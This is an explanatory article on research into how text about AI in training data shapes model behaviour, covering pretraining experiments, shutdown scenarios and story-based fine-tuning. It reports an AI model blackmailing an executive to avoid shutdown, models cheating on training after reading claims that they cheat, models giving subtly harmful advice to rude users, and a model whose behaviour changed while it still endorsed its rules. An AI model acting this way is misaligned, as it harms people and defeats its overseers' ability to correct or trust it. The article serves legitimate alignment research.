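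In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models on documents claiming that Claude cheats to get high scores in training. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but the models cheated more afterwards. Later training removed the worst of this behavior.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of text about AI more broadly. They trained small models from scratch and changed only the material about AI. For one version, they removed most of that material using a filter that looked for names such as HAL 9000. For two others, they added computer-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with a good and a bad option, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before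 any training as an assistant.

| Text about AI in training | Scenarios covered by the extra documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Their effect carried over to scenarios they did not cover and lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so more stories about bad AI don't always produce a worse assistant.

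The test's models were far less capable than current assistants, each version came from a single training run, and choosing an option is much easier than handling someone's email. The filter also removed research and news about AI, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from fiction.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has blamed stories for Claude Opus 4's attempts at blackmail in a test. The model was working with a company's email when it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in up to 96 percent of runs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company's view that the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

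Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues suggest in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They say it probably learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was playing a different character.

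The team then trained models on invented stories about admirable AI systems, none specifically about blackmail. Training on these stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

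These results show that good stories can help, but not that bad stories caused the problem. To test that, the researchers would have had to remove the bad stories and retrain the model. Training without any stories also reduced misconduct. After Sonnet 4 was trained on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, its rate of misconduct across three tests fell from 22 percent to about 1 percent.

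Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of stories. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the technical post.

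### Which characters a model copies

Stories about people can also affect how an AI assistant behaves. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 learned from 6,000 short stories about people who give advice. In 100 of them, someone insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. When the training left out those 100 stories, the figure for rude users was about 1 percent.

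A model can also pick up preferences that no character states. In another set of stories, an adviser always gave good advice, but body language suggested that the adviser liked or disliked working on spreadsheets. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, was then given a choice between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time after stories about advisers who liked spreadsheets, and 16 percent after stories about advisers who disliked them.

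Characters who resembled the assistant had more influence on the model. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal habits, the model copied the helpful characters' habit in about half of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about a tenth. If this holds for fiction about AI, a courteous character who occasionally oversteps, such as Samantha, might influence an assistant more than an openly hostile one. HAL is also courteous, so it is unclear which group he belongs in. *Story Imprinting* tested neither character, and its thousands of near-identical short stories are very different from a few famous films.

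### Whether the effect lasts

When developers keep training a model that has learned from documents, they can undo what it learned. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents saying that AI dispatchers follow a rulebook when they assign crews to trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the rules and choosing the cheapest crews gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the rulebook 90 percent of the time. When 2 percent of the training examples were changed to favour the cheaper crew over the rulebook, the figure fell to 13 percent.

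In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the rulebook about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change. Similarly, an assistant might describe itself as careful with money, perhaps in the tone of a loyal butler, and still overspend.

Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI research from March 2026, which found that such effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason at length. That conflicts with Anthropic's report that its improvements survived later training. The companies may have used different kinds of later training. Baines and colleagues also used documents about a rulebook instead of stories, and they acknowledge that developers may have better methods than the public ones they tested.

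There is fairly strong evidence that adding text can change a model's behaviour in tests, but much weaker evidence that existing science fiction explains how today's assistants behave. A more direct test would be to train two models identically, except that one's training data leaves out fiction about AI, and then compare how they handle the same household errands.
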